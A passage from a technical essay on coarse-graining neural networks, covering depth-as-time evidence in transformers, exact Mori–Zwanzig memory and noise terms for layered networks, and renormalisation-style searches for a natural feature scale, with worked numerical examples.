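These theorems make assumptions about the weights that trained networks may not satisfy. Cohen, Cont and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Properties of Deep Residual Networks*, trained networks of many depths, up to 10,321 layers, and measured how the weights varied from layer to layer. The pattern depended on the nonlinear function. With tanh, a smooth S-shaped curve, the weights varied smoothly even though the training objective did not require it. The limit was a linear differential equation, which is simpler than a neural ODE.

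With ReLU, the function that sets negative values to zero, the weights had a smooth trend plus an irregular part that looked like the steps of a random walk. Cohen and colleagues call this part noise, but removing it from networks trained on a synthetic task raised the training loss about tenfold, so their performance depended on it. In convolutional networks for image classification, with up to 121 layers, the largest weights hardly shrank with depth, and neither an ordinary nor a stochastic differential equation described the limit of increasing depth.

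One reason to expect smoothness is that neighbouring layers that start out similar receive nearly the same gradient, and so change in nearly the same way. Sander and colleagues proved that this keeps the layers of a linear network close throughout training if the initial loss is small. Their proof does not cover nonlinear networks, and most networks start from independent random weights rather than similar ones.

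### Measurements on transformers

Transformers meet the condition on update size fairly well. In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) measured the angle by which each layer turns a token's activation vector in the Pythia family of language models. In Pythia-410m, the first and last layers turn it by nearly 90 degrees, and most middle layers by around 26 degrees. This pattern held for 99.6 per cent of tokens, and the exceptions they checked were the opening tokens of documents. Across Pythia models of different depths, the average turn in the middle layers was roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers.

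The smoothness condition is less well satisfied. Successive updates along a smooth path point in nearly the same direction, but Liu and colleagues found only weak correlation between them in language models. They also trained small residual networks of 6 to 48 layers to imitate a 128-layer teacher network. When all the teacher's layers were identical, its path was smooth, and the error of well-trained students fell roughly as $1/N^3$ with depth $N$. When its layers were independent, the error fell as $1/N$ and successive updates were close to perpendicular, as in the language models. A fit to about 200 models from the Chinchilla study of model scaling gave a depth-dependent loss proportional to $1/N^{1.2 \pm 0.3}$.

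They conclude that most layers in a language model compute similar rough estimates, and that averaging these reduces the error. The exponent alone is weak evidence, because students of the smooth teacher also showed $1/N$ before they had finished training. The uncorrelated updates are harder to reconcile with a smooth path.

Many papers report a different number, the cosine similarity of activations in adjacent layers, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) finds values above 0.95 in some later layers, and *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) takes similarly high values as a sign of smoothness. High similarity shows that the updates are small, but small updates need not be smooth. For example, suppose every update is perpendicular to the current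 activation vector and to all earlier updates, and 0.3 times as long as the vector. The path is then close to a random walk, yet adjacent layers have a similarity of $1/\sqrt{1 + 0.09} = 0.96$.

The weights themselves are partly smooth across layers. According to *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), for most weight matrices in Llama-3.1-8B, the input directions that produce the strongest response change gradually from one layer to the next. The matrices that produce the content that attention copies between tokens show little of this continuity.

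Swapping layers tests the rules more directly. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, compares copying one layer's weights over its neighbour's with exchanging the two layers. Garcia measures the effect by KL divergence, which is 0 if the model's next-token probabilities do not change. If the layers were steps along a smooth path, both interventions would have little effect. If the layers' contributions were small but different, exchanging the layers would still have little effect, because the network adds both contributions in either order, but copying would lose one contribution and count the other twice.

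Both patterns occur. In Llama-3.1-8B, copying gave a divergence below 0.05 for 27 of 31 adjacent pairs. In Qwen3-8B, a model of about the same size, copying gave no divergence below 0.10, and exchange gave much lower divergences. Garcia then deleted three layers from Qwen3-8B. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 10 per cent with layers chosen by the exchange test and by 48 per cent with layers chosen by the copying test. For Llama, perplexity rose by about 40 per cent with either test. Neighbouring layers can therefore be near-copies in one transformer and not in another, so an analyst has to check each model.

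These figures are averages over prompts. The most similar pair of layers in the older model GPT-2 Medium had a mean divergence of 0.036, but a divergence of 0.25 on the worst of 100 prompts.

Over longer distances, the order of the layers matters. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) compares ordinary transformers with ones that gain layers during training. It reports that swapping single layers did little harm except at the input, while swapping eight-layer blocks in the middle of the ordinary model reduced its performance to chance. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) tested Llama 3.1 70B on ten grade-school maths problems and found that the layers' updates became much smaller relative to the residual stream around the middle of the model. Layers tended to erase what the stream contained before that point and to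 strengthen it afterwards. Skipping a layer in the second half also had much less effect on what later layers computed.

The best evidence that depth behaves like time comes from comparing models of different depths. Csordás and colleagues fitted linear maps from the layers of a shallow Qwen model to those of a deeper one, and layers at the same fraction of the depth matched best. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) finds the same pattern in small transformers trained on synthetic data. This is what $s = n/N$ predicts, at least for the overall course of the computation, though individual layers can still differ from their neighbours, as in the shrinking zigzag.

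### Discrete steps, few steps and a different rule at each step

A network differs from a continuous system in three ways, and these affect closure very differently. People who doubt the analogy often treat them as one difference when they say that a network "is not a continuous system".

A discrete system can have an exact closure, as Israeli and Goldenfeld's cellular automata do. A continuous limit would let an analyst use calculus, but closure does not require one.

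Having few steps limits both averaging and scale separation. If 32 layers make independent errors of equal size, the total error is typically $1/\sqrt{32}$, or 18 per cent, of what it would be if the errors all pointed the same way. For ten billion molecular collisions, the fraction is 0.001 per cent. In a 32-layer network, the longest-lived feature lasts 32 layers and the shortest-lived lasts one, a factor of 32, whereas the mist droplet's velocity outlasts the effect of a molecular collision by a factor of thousands.

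Sander and colleagues ran into a related problem when they tried to save memory by recovering a network's earlier activations from later ones, subtracting each update in reverse order. For well-behaved updates that shrink with depth, the error falls as $1/N$ even if neighbouring layers are unrelated. But the method failed on a 23-block stage when they used it to train ResNet-101, a standard image classifier, which they attribute to insufficient depth.

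But errors also have fewer steps in which to grow in a short network. An error that increases by 10 per cent per step is 21 times larger after 32 steps and nearly 14,000 times larger after 100. This matters because training makes each layer of a Pythia model amplify small differences more, according to *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026).

The separate rule for each layer does the most damage, although closure can survive it in principle. The analyst can allow a different coarse rule $G_n$, and even different coarse variables $c_n$, at each layer:

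$$c_{n+1}(F_n(x)) = G_n(c_n(x)).$$

When the update rule can change from layer to layer, closure at one layer is no evidence of closure at the next. Suppose we track one number and discard another. For nine layers the tracked number depends only on itself, but the tenth layer adds the discarded number to it. The description stops being closed there, and no test of the first nine layers would have revealed this. Fluid modellers don't have this problem, because a fluid follows the same equation at every moment.

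If the rule changed slowly with depth, a few well-chosen layers would suffice to calibrate the others. Smoothness therefore matters more for calibration than for obtaining a differential equation. On present evidence, an analyst should expect to check every layer of a model like Qwen3-8B, but might need to check fewer in the middle of Llama-3.1-8B. Coarse variables that describe the combined effect of a group of layers look more promising than variables meant to hold at each layer, because averaging can work within a group. Even then, the guarantee is for typical inputs. Liu and colleagues note that the $1/N$ law assumes independent errors, and that if the errors are aligned, extra depth need not reduce the total error at all.

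### Networks with one rule for every layer

Architectures whose blocks all share the same weights avoid the worst of these problems. Such a network applies a single rule repeatedly, which the textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) identifies with Euler's method. Sander and colleagues trained an image classifier with shared weights within each stage, then copied the weights into deeper networks with shorter steps. Accuracy on ImageNet stayed above 72 per cent, as one would expect if the layers were following an underlying equation. However, separate rules do seem to improve accuracy. In a version with 100 blocks per stage, giving each block its own weights and continuing training raised accuracy from 73.1 to 75.1 per cent, and an ordinary ResNet-101 reached 77.8.

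Shared rules can produce scale separation. *Uniform Scaling Limits in AdamW-Trained Transformers* (2026) treats tokens as interacting particles that move one another through attention as depth increases. In a simple version with the same rule at every depth, each token is a point on a circle and moves towards a weighted average of all the tokens. The weight that token $i$ gives token $j$ is proportional to $e^{\beta \cos\theta_{ij}}$, where $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between them and $\beta$ sets how strongly attention favours nearby tokens.

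With $\beta = 9$ and two equal groups of tokens 90 degrees apart, the spread within each group shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 per unit of depth. But only about 0.01 per cent of each token's attention goes to the other group, so the groups take around 450 units to merge. After a short fast phase, the future positions of the two groups can be predicted from their current positions, without knowing the scatter within each group.

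Like the droplet and unlike turbulence, this closure has a gap between scales. But a 32-layer network has too few layers to show the whole slow phase. An Euler step of more than 2 units would make the tokens overshoot and the groups break up, so 32 layers cover at most 64 units. The groups would hardly move in that span, which is the main reason their positions would be easy to predict.

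## Memory terms written out for a layered network

The Mori–Zwanzig identity for a fluid contains an integral over past time. A network has only a small number of layers, often with a different rule at each one, but we can still eliminate the discarded variables exactly. A finite sum replaces the integral, and the derivation does not require depth to be continuous.

### The equation for a linear stack

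Split the state at layer $n$ into a resolved part $r_n$, which the analyst keeps, and an unresolved part $u_n$. Suppose for now that the layers are linear and all apply the same matrices:

$$r_{n+1} = A_{rr}r_n + A_{ru}u_n, \qquad u_{n+1} = A_{ur}r_n + A_{uu}u_n.$$

The matrix $A_{ru}$ passes information from the unresolved part to the resolved part, and $A_{ur}$ passes it the other way. After one layer, $u_1 = A_{ur}r_0 + A_{uu}u_0$. After two, $u_2 = A_{ur}r_1 + A_{uu}A_{ur}r_0 + A_{uu}^2u_0$. Each further layer multiplies everything already in $u$ by $A_{uu}$ and adds a fresh contribution from $r$. Continuing to layer $n$ and putting the result into the first equation gives

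$$r_{n+1} = A_{rr}r_n + \sum_{j=0}^{n-1}A_{ru}A_{uu}^{\,j}A_{ur}\,r_{n-1-j} + A_{ru}A_{uu}^{\,n}u_0.$$

The three terms are, in order, the Markovian, memory and noise terms. In the memory term, an earlier value of $r$ enters the unresolved part, stays there for $j$ layers and then returns to the resolved part. The memory kernel for lag $j$ is the matrix $A_{ru}A_{uu}^{\,j}A_{ur}$, which applies these three steps.

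The household from the beginning shows the three terms in pounds. Its current account keeps 0.927 of its balance each year and receives 0.206 of the savings, while the savings keep 0.824 of theirs and receive 0.103 of the current account. With 1,000 in the current account and 5,000 in savings, the current balance is 1,957 after one year. After two years, it is

$$\underbrace{0.927\times1957}_{1814} + \underbrace{0.206\times0.103\times1000}_{21} + \underbrace{0.206\times0.824\times5000}_{849} = 2684.$$

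Most networks also add a constant, called a bias, at each layer. *Partial Observation of Linear Systems with the Mori-Zwanzig Formalism* includes such constants in the continuous version of this calculation, where they appear in the Markovian and memory terms but not in the noise term.

### Whether the memory fades within 12 layers

How long the discarded part $u$ matters depends on $A_{uu}$. Suppose $u$ is a single number and each layer multiplies it by the same factor, $A_{uu}$. In a 12-layer network, the noise term in the last update then contains $A_{uu}^{11}$.

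| | Carry-over 0.5 | Carry-over 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the starting value after 11 steps | 0.0005 | 0.80 |
| Share of the memory weights in the four most recent lags | 94% | 39% |
| Steps until the weight falls to 0.0005 | 11 | about 380 |

If the factor is 0.5, an analyst could keep four lags and drop the noise term without much loss. If it is 0.98, the last layer still receives most of what the discarded part held at the start, and a few recent layers cannot replace the full history.

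The second case is closer to a transformer, because each block only adds to the residual stream, which makes $A_{uu}$ the identity matrix plus a small term. The value 0.98 is only an illustration, and a real network has many directions with different factors. The erasing and strengthening layers that Csordás and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 70B would correspond to factors below and above 1, respectively.

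Making a network deeper, with smaller updates at each layer, does not necessarily make the memory negligible compared with a layer's direct update. Suppose $A_{ru}$ and $A_{ur}$ both shrink as $1/N$ in a network of $N$ layers. Each kernel contains one factor of each, so it shrinks as $1/N^2$. But if the discarded part barely fades, up to $N$ such kernels contribute at every layer, and their sum shrinks only as $1/N$, the same rate as the direct update.

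### When every layer has its own matrices

If the matrices differ from layer to layer, the powers of $A_{uu}$ become products. The contribution of $r_m$ to $r_{n+1}$ passes through the kernel

$$K_{n,m} = A_{ru}^{(n)}\,A_{uu}^{(n-1)}\cdots A_{uu}^{(m+1)}\,A_{ur}^{(m)},$$

where the number in brackets is the layer to which a matrix belongs. With shared matrices, the kernel depends only on the lag, so a 12-layer network has 11 of them. With separate matrices, there is one for every pair of layers, or $12\times11/2 = 66$. For 32 layers, the numbers are 31 and 496.

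Multiplying the matrices in a different order generally gives a different result. *From Embeddings to Dyson Series* (2026) describes a transformer's forward pass as an ordered product of this kind, with depth as a discrete time axis, and compares it to a quantum system whose forces change over time. It also notes that a real transformer's operators depend on the current state as well as the layer. The linear stack leaves out this dependence on the state.

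Memory kernels in physics can also depend on two separate times instead of on the lag between them, just as $K_{n,m}$ depends on two layers. In *On the "generalized Generalized Langevin Equation"*, Meyer, Voigtmann and Schilling (2017) derived an exact equation with such a kernel for a coarse variable in a system that is not in a steady state, such as a protein that an experimenter is stretching. The derivation allows the rule to change over time and does not assume scale separation. In a steady state, an experimenter can recover the kernel from the correlations between the variable's present and later values, using a standard transform. Meyer and colleagues note that this method no longer works once the kernel depends on both times.

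The turbulence models show how much that shortcut helps. De Wit and colleagues learned their kernels from up to 5 million particle paths in a flow whose statistics do not change with time, so the same kernel applies at each of the nearly 2,000 moments recorded per path. They first fitted a rule that uses the present state, then a kernel for the previous step that predicts the first rule's errors, and so on. Even with so much data, increasing the number of paths from 500,000 to 5 million still improved the predicted frequency of violent accelerations.

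In a 12-layer network with a separate rule for each layer, one run gives one example of the path from layer 0 to layer 11. An analyst can get more examples by running the network on millions of inputs or, if the layers are linear, by multiplying out the known weights. Averaging over inputs is an advantage over most laboratory experiments, but the estimate depends on which inputs the analyst chose.

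Some recent measurements suggest that the number of kernels might be smaller in practice. Kayal and Dashti (2026), in *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, fitted a single linear map to all the layer transitions of seven Qwen and Llama models, with a separate map for each of 57 exam subjects. In every model, the map explained about 0.99 of the variance at each interior step. In the 36-layer Qwen2.5-3B, it explained none of the variance at the first step and 0.73 at the last.

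This is good evidence for slow carry-over but weaker evidence for a shared rule. Kayal and Dashti define variance explained as one minus the squared relative error, so a prediction that is off by 10 per cent scores 0.99. On five subjects, the average error over all layers was 0.190 with the fitted map and 0.245 with the guess that nothing changes, so the map removes only about a fifth of the no-change error. The memory kernels depend, through $A_{ru}$ and $A_{ur}$, on what the layers change, which the shared map mostly misses. The test also starts each prediction from the true state at the previous layer, so it does not measure how errors would build up over several layers.

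### The same equation for nonlinear networks

A stack of linear layers is equivalent to a single matrix, so it is a poor model of what depth does in a trained network. *The Mori-Zwanzig formulation of deep learning* (Venturi and Li, 2022) derives an exact equation for nonlinear networks whose layers all differ. Earlier discrete derivations covered only systems that apply the same rule at every step.

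They treat a network as a discrete random process,

$$X_{n+1} = F_n(X_n) + \xi_n,$$

where $F_n$ is the ordinary computation of a layer and $\xi_n$ is a random vector that the designer adds to its output. The random vectors are independent of one another and of all earlier activations. Setting them to zero gives back an ordinary network.

Instead of following the activations, most of their analysis follows functions of the activations, starting from the output and moving back towards the input. Let $g(X_L)$ be the output of interest in a network of $L$ layers, and define

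$$q_n(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[g(X_L)\mid X_{L-n} = x\right].$$

The function $q_n(x)$ is the expected output, averaged over the added randomness, if the activations $n$ layers before the end equal $x$. At $n = 0$ it is $g$, and at $n = L$ it is the function that the whole network computes. To move back one layer, we average $q_n$ over everything that the layer could produce from $x$. This operation, $\mathcal T_n$, is linear in $q_n$ even when the layer is not linear in $x$, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The derivation for the linear stack therefore also applies here, with functions in place of vectors.

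The household calculation can also be run backwards, starting from the current-account balance two years from now. Only money in the current account counts at that point, so the weights on the current account and savings are (1, 0). One year earlier they are (0.927, 0.206), and two years earlier they are about (0.88, 0.36). Applying the two-year weights to the starting balances of 1,000 and 5,000 gives 2,684 again.

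Let $\mathcal P$ be a projection that keeps part of a function, for instance its best approximation by a constant plus a weighted sum of the activations, and let $\mathcal Q$ give the remainder. Then

$$q_{n+1} = \mathcal T_n\mathcal P q_n + \mathcal T_n\sum_{m=0}^{n-1}\Phi_{n,m}\mathcal P q_m + \mathcal T_n\Phi_{n,0}\mathcal Q q_0, \qquad \Phi_{n,m} = (\mathcal Q\mathcal T_{n-1})\cdots(\mathcal Q\mathcal T_m).$$

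These are again a Markovian term (which Venturi and Li call the streaming term), a memory term and a noise term. The operator $\Phi_{n,m}$ corresponds to the product of $A_{uu}$ matrices. Venturi and Li stress that the noise term is very different from the random vectors $\xi_n$. A network with no added randomness can still have a noise term.

Running backwards also changes the source of the noise term, which is now the part of the *output* function that the projection discards. If the output is a weighted sum of the last activations and the projection keeps such sums, the noise term is zero. Discarded details of the input can still affect the output in this case. In the household example, the final current balance is a resolved quantity, so the backward noise term vanishes, yet each pound of initial savings still adds 36 pence to the result. An analyst has to look at the forward equation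 or the complete function $q_L$ to find the effect of unresolved input details.

### When the memory provably decays

Venturi and Li prove decay using the operator $\mathcal Q\mathcal T_m$, which takes one backward step and then removes the resolved part. This operator is a contraction if it multiplies the squared size of any function by at most a fixed $\kappa < 1$, in which case $n$ such steps multiply it by at most $\kappa^n$. The memory operator and the noise term then decay exponentially with the number of layers.

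For a deterministic network, contraction depends on the weights. Venturi and Li study layers that apply tanh, which keeps every activation between −1 and 1, and use a projection onto functions of the form "constant plus weighted sum". In a two-layer network, the memory term is small if the second layer is nearly linear over this range, and tanh is nearly linear when its inputs are small. They trained a network with 20 neurons per layer to fit a wavy curve while limiting the size of the second layer's weight matrix to 0.1. The part of the function that the projection discarded was 0.00075 times the size of the output function. They add that the memory term is not guaranteed to be small if training does not constrain the weights.

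In the same example, the memory vanishes as the second layer becomes nearly linear, and a one-layer network with 61 parameters can then replace the original one with 480. Venturi and Li reasonably present this as a way to compress networks. But if a network needs its depth, a simple projection of this kind should leave a significant memory term.

Added randomness can secure a contraction whatever the weights are. It blurs the output of each layer, and fine differences between activations then have less effect on the expected output. For random vectors whose components are uniform between $-b_n$ and $b_n$, the theorem gives the amplitude that is sufficient. With 100 neurons per layer and $\kappa = 0.0001$, the first layer needs $b_0 \approx 0.55$. As the number of neurons grows, the required amplitude approaches

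$$b_n = n + \tfrac12.$$

In a 12-layer network, the last amplitude is 11.5. The layer's own signal lies between −1 and 1, so the added randomness covers a range more than ten times as wide. An analyst would have to average many runs to recover the expected output.

Some of the guaranteed shrinkage also comes from how Venturi and Li measure a function's size. They integrate its square over the full range of a layer's activations without dividing by the volume of that range. Because the added randomness increases towards the output, each step back leads to a smaller range. With 100 neurons, reducing the half-width from 12.5 to 11.5 multiplies the volume by $(11.5/12.5)^{100} \approx 0.0002$, so a function's measured size falls steeply even if its typical values stay the same. If the randomness has the same amplitude in every layer, this effect disappears, and the theorem guarantees a contraction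 for 100 neurons only when the amplitude exceeds about 144. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a particular network's memory may well fade with far less randomness.

None of this carries over to a deterministic residual network. As the amplitude goes to zero, the bound in the theorem grows without limit, so it no longer constrains the memory. The theorem also assumes that each layer's outputs lie in a fixed box, but a residual stream accumulates updates and has no such limit. More directly, if a layer leaves its input unchanged, moving a function back through it returns the same function, so whatever the projection discarded stays the same size and the shrinkage factor is 1. A layer that changes the stream only slightly will have a factor near 1 for smooth functions, as with the carry-over of 0.98.

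The equation does not need randomness. Glatzel and Schilling (2021), in *Comments on the validity of the non-stationary Generalized Langevin Equation*, show for physical systems that the coarse equation has the same form whether the detailed dynamics are deterministic or random. In a network, too, added randomness affects the size of the memory and noise terms, but the equation is exact without it.

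Discrete layers therefore don't prevent us from writing an exact equation. But nothing guarantees that the memory in a residual network will fade within the available layers, and an analyst can't compensate by averaging over time, as fluid modellers do. Venturi and Li leave finding good approximations of the memory and noise terms as an open problem.

### Noise relative to a distribution of inputs

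In the linear stack, the noise term is $A_{ru}A_{uu}^{\,n}u_0$. It is unknown but not random, like the savings balance that the bookkeeper cannot see. The same holds in the general case, where the term depends on time and on the full starting state (*Mori-Zwanzig mode decomposition*, 2023). A transformer computes that starting state from its input, so whoever chooses the input also chooses $u_0$, within the limits of what real inputs can produce.

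This term is usually treated as noise because it is uncorrelated with the resolved variables. That is true by construction in Mori's version of the formalism, where the projection keeps the linear prediction from the resolved variables that is best on average and discards the rest. *Data-Driven Mori-Zwanzig* (2023) defines this split through an inner product, which measures how far two quantities overlap. In Mori's version, the inner product is the average of their product over a chosen distribution of states, so the split depends on which distribution is chosen.

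Suppose a resolved variable $r$ is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and its next value is $r^2$. The best linear prediction of $r^2$ is the constant 1/3, because $r$ and $-r$ have the same square. The remainder, $r^2 - 1/3$, has zero correlation with $r$, so a modeller might call it noise. But if the inputs are restricted to $r$ between 0 and 1, the same rule gives a correlation of 0.97 between $r$ and this remainder.

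The remainder in this example is a function of the resolved variable, so the description is closed and needs no noise term. *Koopman Operator, Geometry, and Learning* (2020) warns against modelling such a term as random, as is common in the Mori–Zwanzig literature. It attributes the noise and memory terms partly to a poor choice of variables. In a network, the corresponding mistake would be to restrict the coarse rule to linear functions of the features and then attribute the resulting error to interference between features.

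The same thing can happen with variables that are truly missing. Suppose an analyst keeps a feature for "this text is in French" and discards one for "this text is about Paris". The two tend to occur together in ordinary text, so the projection attributes the average Paris activation that accompanies French to the French feature. Only deviations from that average go into the noise term. These deviations cancel over ordinary text, but in a collection of French texts about Tokyo they are negative every time, so the "noise" pushes the resolved features in a consistent direction even without an attacker.

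Venturi and Li's example of a small memory term has a similar limitation. Their projection averages over all combinations of activations between −1 and 1 with equal weight, but a trained network's activations on real inputs are unlikely to be spread so evenly. The discarded part could be tiny on this average and much larger on the combinations that real inputs produce.

Even under the original distribution, the lack of correlation can be temporary. Meyer and colleagues found that, in systems that are not in a steady state, the noise term is uncorrelated with the coarse variable at the starting time but generally correlated with it later. For slow processes, the correlation starts at zero and then becomes negative. A network's layers all come after its starting state, so finding no correlation at the input does not rule it out at layer 10.

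Fading memory gives a stronger kind of protection, because it limits the noise term for every starting state. Suppose 100 discarded numbers, each starting at +1 or −1, feed into one resolved number. Each layer adds 0.002 times each of 50 discarded numbers to the resolved number and subtracts 0.002 times each of the other 50. Nothing else changes the resolved number, and it does not affect the discarded ones. Over 12 layers, the resolved number shifts as follows.

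| Carry-over | Typical shift, independent random signs | Largest possible shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| 0.98 | 0.22 | 2.15 |

If the resolved number starts at 1 and the carry-over is 0.5, no choice of signs can bring the resolved number below 0.6. If the carry-over is 0.98, it will usually finish between about 0.8 and 1.2, but the worst choice of signs takes it to −1.15. On random inputs, the discarded numbers are uncorrelated with the resolved one in both networks, so the analyst could not identify the safe network by testing for correlation, but could do so from a limit on how much the discarded part can carry forward.

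The worst choice requires control over all 100 signs. An attacker may not have that control, because a network computes its starting activations from pixels or words, and many combinations of signs may be unreachable. We would need to test attacks on real networks to measure how much of the largest possible shift an attacker can achieve.

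## The search for a natural scale in trained networks

An analyst must decide what to discard from a network before limiting what the discarded part can do. Waves can be ordered by size, but a list of features has no such order. Greenspan and colleagues hope that renormalisation can supply an order for features.

### Renormalisation in a row of magnets

Take a long row of tiny magnets, each pointing up or down. A coupling $K$ makes neighbours tend to agree, and a field $h$ makes every magnet tend to point up. One step of renormalisation has two parts. We first remove fine detail by summing over both positions of every second magnet. The remaining magnets still influence one another through the ones we removed, and in a row this influence has the same form as before, with a new coupling $K'$ and a new field $h'$. We then rescale, so that the distance between remaining magnets counts as one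 unit again. For a weak field,

$$\tanh K' = \tanh^2 K, \qquad h' = h\,(1+\tanh 2K).$$

Repeating the step gives a sequence that physicists call a flow.

| Steps | Magnets left | Coupling | Field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | all | 1.00 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 0.66 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 1 in 4 | 0.35 | 0.037 |
| 3 | 1 in 8 | 0.11 | 0.059 |
| 4 | 1 in 16 | 0.01 | 0.072 |

A quantity is relevant if it grows along the flow and irrelevant if it shrinks. Here the field is relevant and the coupling is irrelevant, so from far away the row looks like independent magnets in a field. But that field is seven times as strong as the original, because the coupling strengthened it before fading, so discarding a detail like the coupling requires correcting the parameters that remain.

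A row of magnets is an easy case. Greenspan and colleagues note that removing magnets in this way from a two-dimensional grid gives an exact description in which distant magnets influence one another directly. Physicists can delete those long-range influences, but the description is then no longer exact. A scheme's usefulness depends on which details it removes and in what order.

### Candidate scales

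In physics, the order comes from distance, energy or momentum. The closest counterpart in machine learning is the noise level in a diffusion model, which generates images by starting from noise and removing it in small steps. Adding noise to an image wipes out textures and edges before the overall composition, so the noise level ranks details from fine to coarse. If researchers add more than a critical amount of noise, the model can remove it but no longer recovers the kind of object the image showed. But designers build this scale into diffusion models, and ordinary language models have nothing like it.

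For language models, Greenspan and colleagues consider the length of text over which something stays constant. Topic and speaker persist for pages, while grammatical details change from word to word. Training data may limit this scale. In an artificial language with a known hierarchy, a finite training set limits how far apart words can be for a network to learn that they are related.

Another candidate comes from kernels. A kernel is a table of similarities between inputs. The neural tangent kernel, for example, records how much a training step on one input changes the output on another. Its eigenvectors are patterns across inputs, and in the simplest theory each eigenvalue determines how fast the network learns the corresponding pattern. An analyst would keep the patterns with large eigenvalues and drop the rest.

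Greenspan and colleagues want the cutoffs an analyst imposes, such as the size of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, to match the finest structure the network has learned.

They think a single natural scale, "if it exists", would probably combine several of these candidates, and they warn that ordering by text length may not match ordering by kernel eigenvalues. In physics, many different schemes lead to the same large-scale theory, so the choice of scheme matters little. Whether this is also true for networks is an open question.

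### The bounded-influence criterion

Greenspan and colleagues do have a test that any proposed scale must pass. Let $h$ be the activations and $X$ a chosen observable, such as the probability that a model refuses a request. For every allowed change $\delta$ confined to the discarded directions,

$$|X(h+\delta) - X(h)| \le \varepsilon.$$

The criterion is looser than strict closure because it allows an error $\varepsilon$ and applies only to the chosen observable. It must also state how large $\delta$ may be, because if $X$ depends linearly on a discarded direction, however weakly, a large enough change along that direction will change $X$ by more than $\varepsilon$.

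The directions along which activations vary least can account for most of the variance in the output. Suppose an activation vector has two independent components with mean zero, $h_1$ with variance 1 and $h_2$ with variance 0.01, and the output is $X = h_1 + 100\,h_2$. Then $h_1$ contributes 1 to the variance of the output, and $h_2$ contributes $100^2 \times 0.01 = 100$. An analyst who keeps only $h_1$, because it accounts for 99 per cent of the activations' variance, therefore loses 99 per cent of the output's variance.

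The table varies the discarded component while the kept one stays the same.

| Variance of the discarded component | Weight in the output | Share of output variance | Output change from a push of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 99% | 50 |
| 0.0001 | 10 | 1% | 5 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.01% | 0.05 |

Dropping the component in the middle row loses 1 per cent of the output's variance on ordinary inputs, which most analysts would accept. But a push of 0.5 along it moves the output by 5, ten times as much as the same push along the kept component. A component's typical effect depends on its weight and variance, but its worst-case effect depends on its weight and how far someone can push along it. Variance matters to the worst case only if it reflects the range that inputs can reach.

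The middle row is likely because superposition relies on features being rare. A feature that is active at strength 1 on one input in 10,000 has a variance of about 0.0001. If its weight is 10, it moves the output by 10 whenever it is active. A variance cutoff will tend to discard rare features first, and some dangerous behaviours are rare.

Variance also depends on arbitrary units. If one layer multiplies the second component by 10 and the next layer divides its weight on that component by 10, the network computes the same function, but the component's variance is 100 times larger. In a network without normalisation layers, training could settle on either version. The rescaling step in physics removes this kind of ambiguity, but Greenspan and colleagues say the principles for a corresponding step in networks are still unknown.

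Testing discarded directions one at a time is not enough either, because small effects can add up and features can compensate for one another. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment on refusal in the language model Gemma2-2B-Instruct that required removing 2,538 sparse-autoencoder features, because "backup" features became active when others were suppressed. Removing the features one at a time could have made many of them seem safe to discard.

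The answer can depend on a quantity even if it is correctly measured as shrinking along the flow. Physicists call such a quantity dangerously irrelevant. For example, suppose a magnet settles at the value of $m$ that minimises $-m^2 + u\,m^4$. The minimum is at $m = 1/\sqrt{2u}$, which is about 7 for $u = 0.01$ and 71 for $u = 0.0001$. Setting $u$ to zero because it is tiny removes the minimum. Greenspan and colleagues list a dangerously irrelevant feature among the ways their programme could fail, along with ordering features by the wrong scale, cutting at the wrong point and keeping too little detail for the computation.

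The choice of observable also matters. A language model samples each word from its predicted probabilities and adds it to the next input, so a limit on how far the discarded part can move the probabilities at one step does not limit how far a whole conversation can drift. A commenter on *Renormalization Redux*, a forum post that argues for using field theory in interpretability, raised the opposite problem. A model may digress and then return to its topic, so a method that preserves every word prediction would keep detail that makes no difference in the end. The commenter saw no principled way to decide from inside the network which details matter.

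### Gaps, power laws and averages

Greenspan and colleagues give no measured sizes for the spectral gaps that they take as hints of a natural scale. The blog post Fruit of Preterition, which is marked "Written with Claude", proposes a way to use such gaps. The method turns a kernel into a random walk between strongly connected units and uses the gap in the walk's spectrum to determine the number of coarse variables. If there is no gap, the analyst should distrust the coarse description. The post also suggests grouping inputs first, because averaging over all contexts might hide gaps that exist within each one. It reports no experiments.

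Real spectra often have no obvious place to cut. In *Field theory approach to DNNs, a potential common language*, Ringel (2025) contrasts a textbook kernel, which has a fixed number of equal eigenvalues and nothing below them, with the kernels of real data, whose eigenvalues typically follow a power law, $\lambda_k \propto k^{-1-\alpha}$. For example, with $\alpha = 0.5$, the tail looks like this:

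| Patterns kept | Share of the eigenvalue total left in the tail | Next eigenvalue, relative to the last one kept |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24% | 0.87 |
| 100 | 8% | 0.985 |
| 1,000 | 2.4% | 0.9985 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of patterns leaves a smaller tail, but the drop at the cut becomes harder to see.

As with turbulence, the lack of a gap does not rule out a good coarse description. Howard, Maiti, Jefferson and Ringel applied renormalisation to infinitely wide networks, for which the theory reduces to a standard statistical method called Gaussian process regression. They removed the patterns with the smallest eigenvalues, which the network could not learn from the available data. As Ringel explains, the removed patterns come back as extra noise in the training labels:

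$$T_{\text{new}} = T + \sum_{\text{removed } k}\lambda_k.$$

Here $T$ is the variance of the label noise. When this noise is large enough, a network trained on $P$ examples learns a fraction $\lambda_k/(\lambda_k + T/P)$ of pattern $k$.

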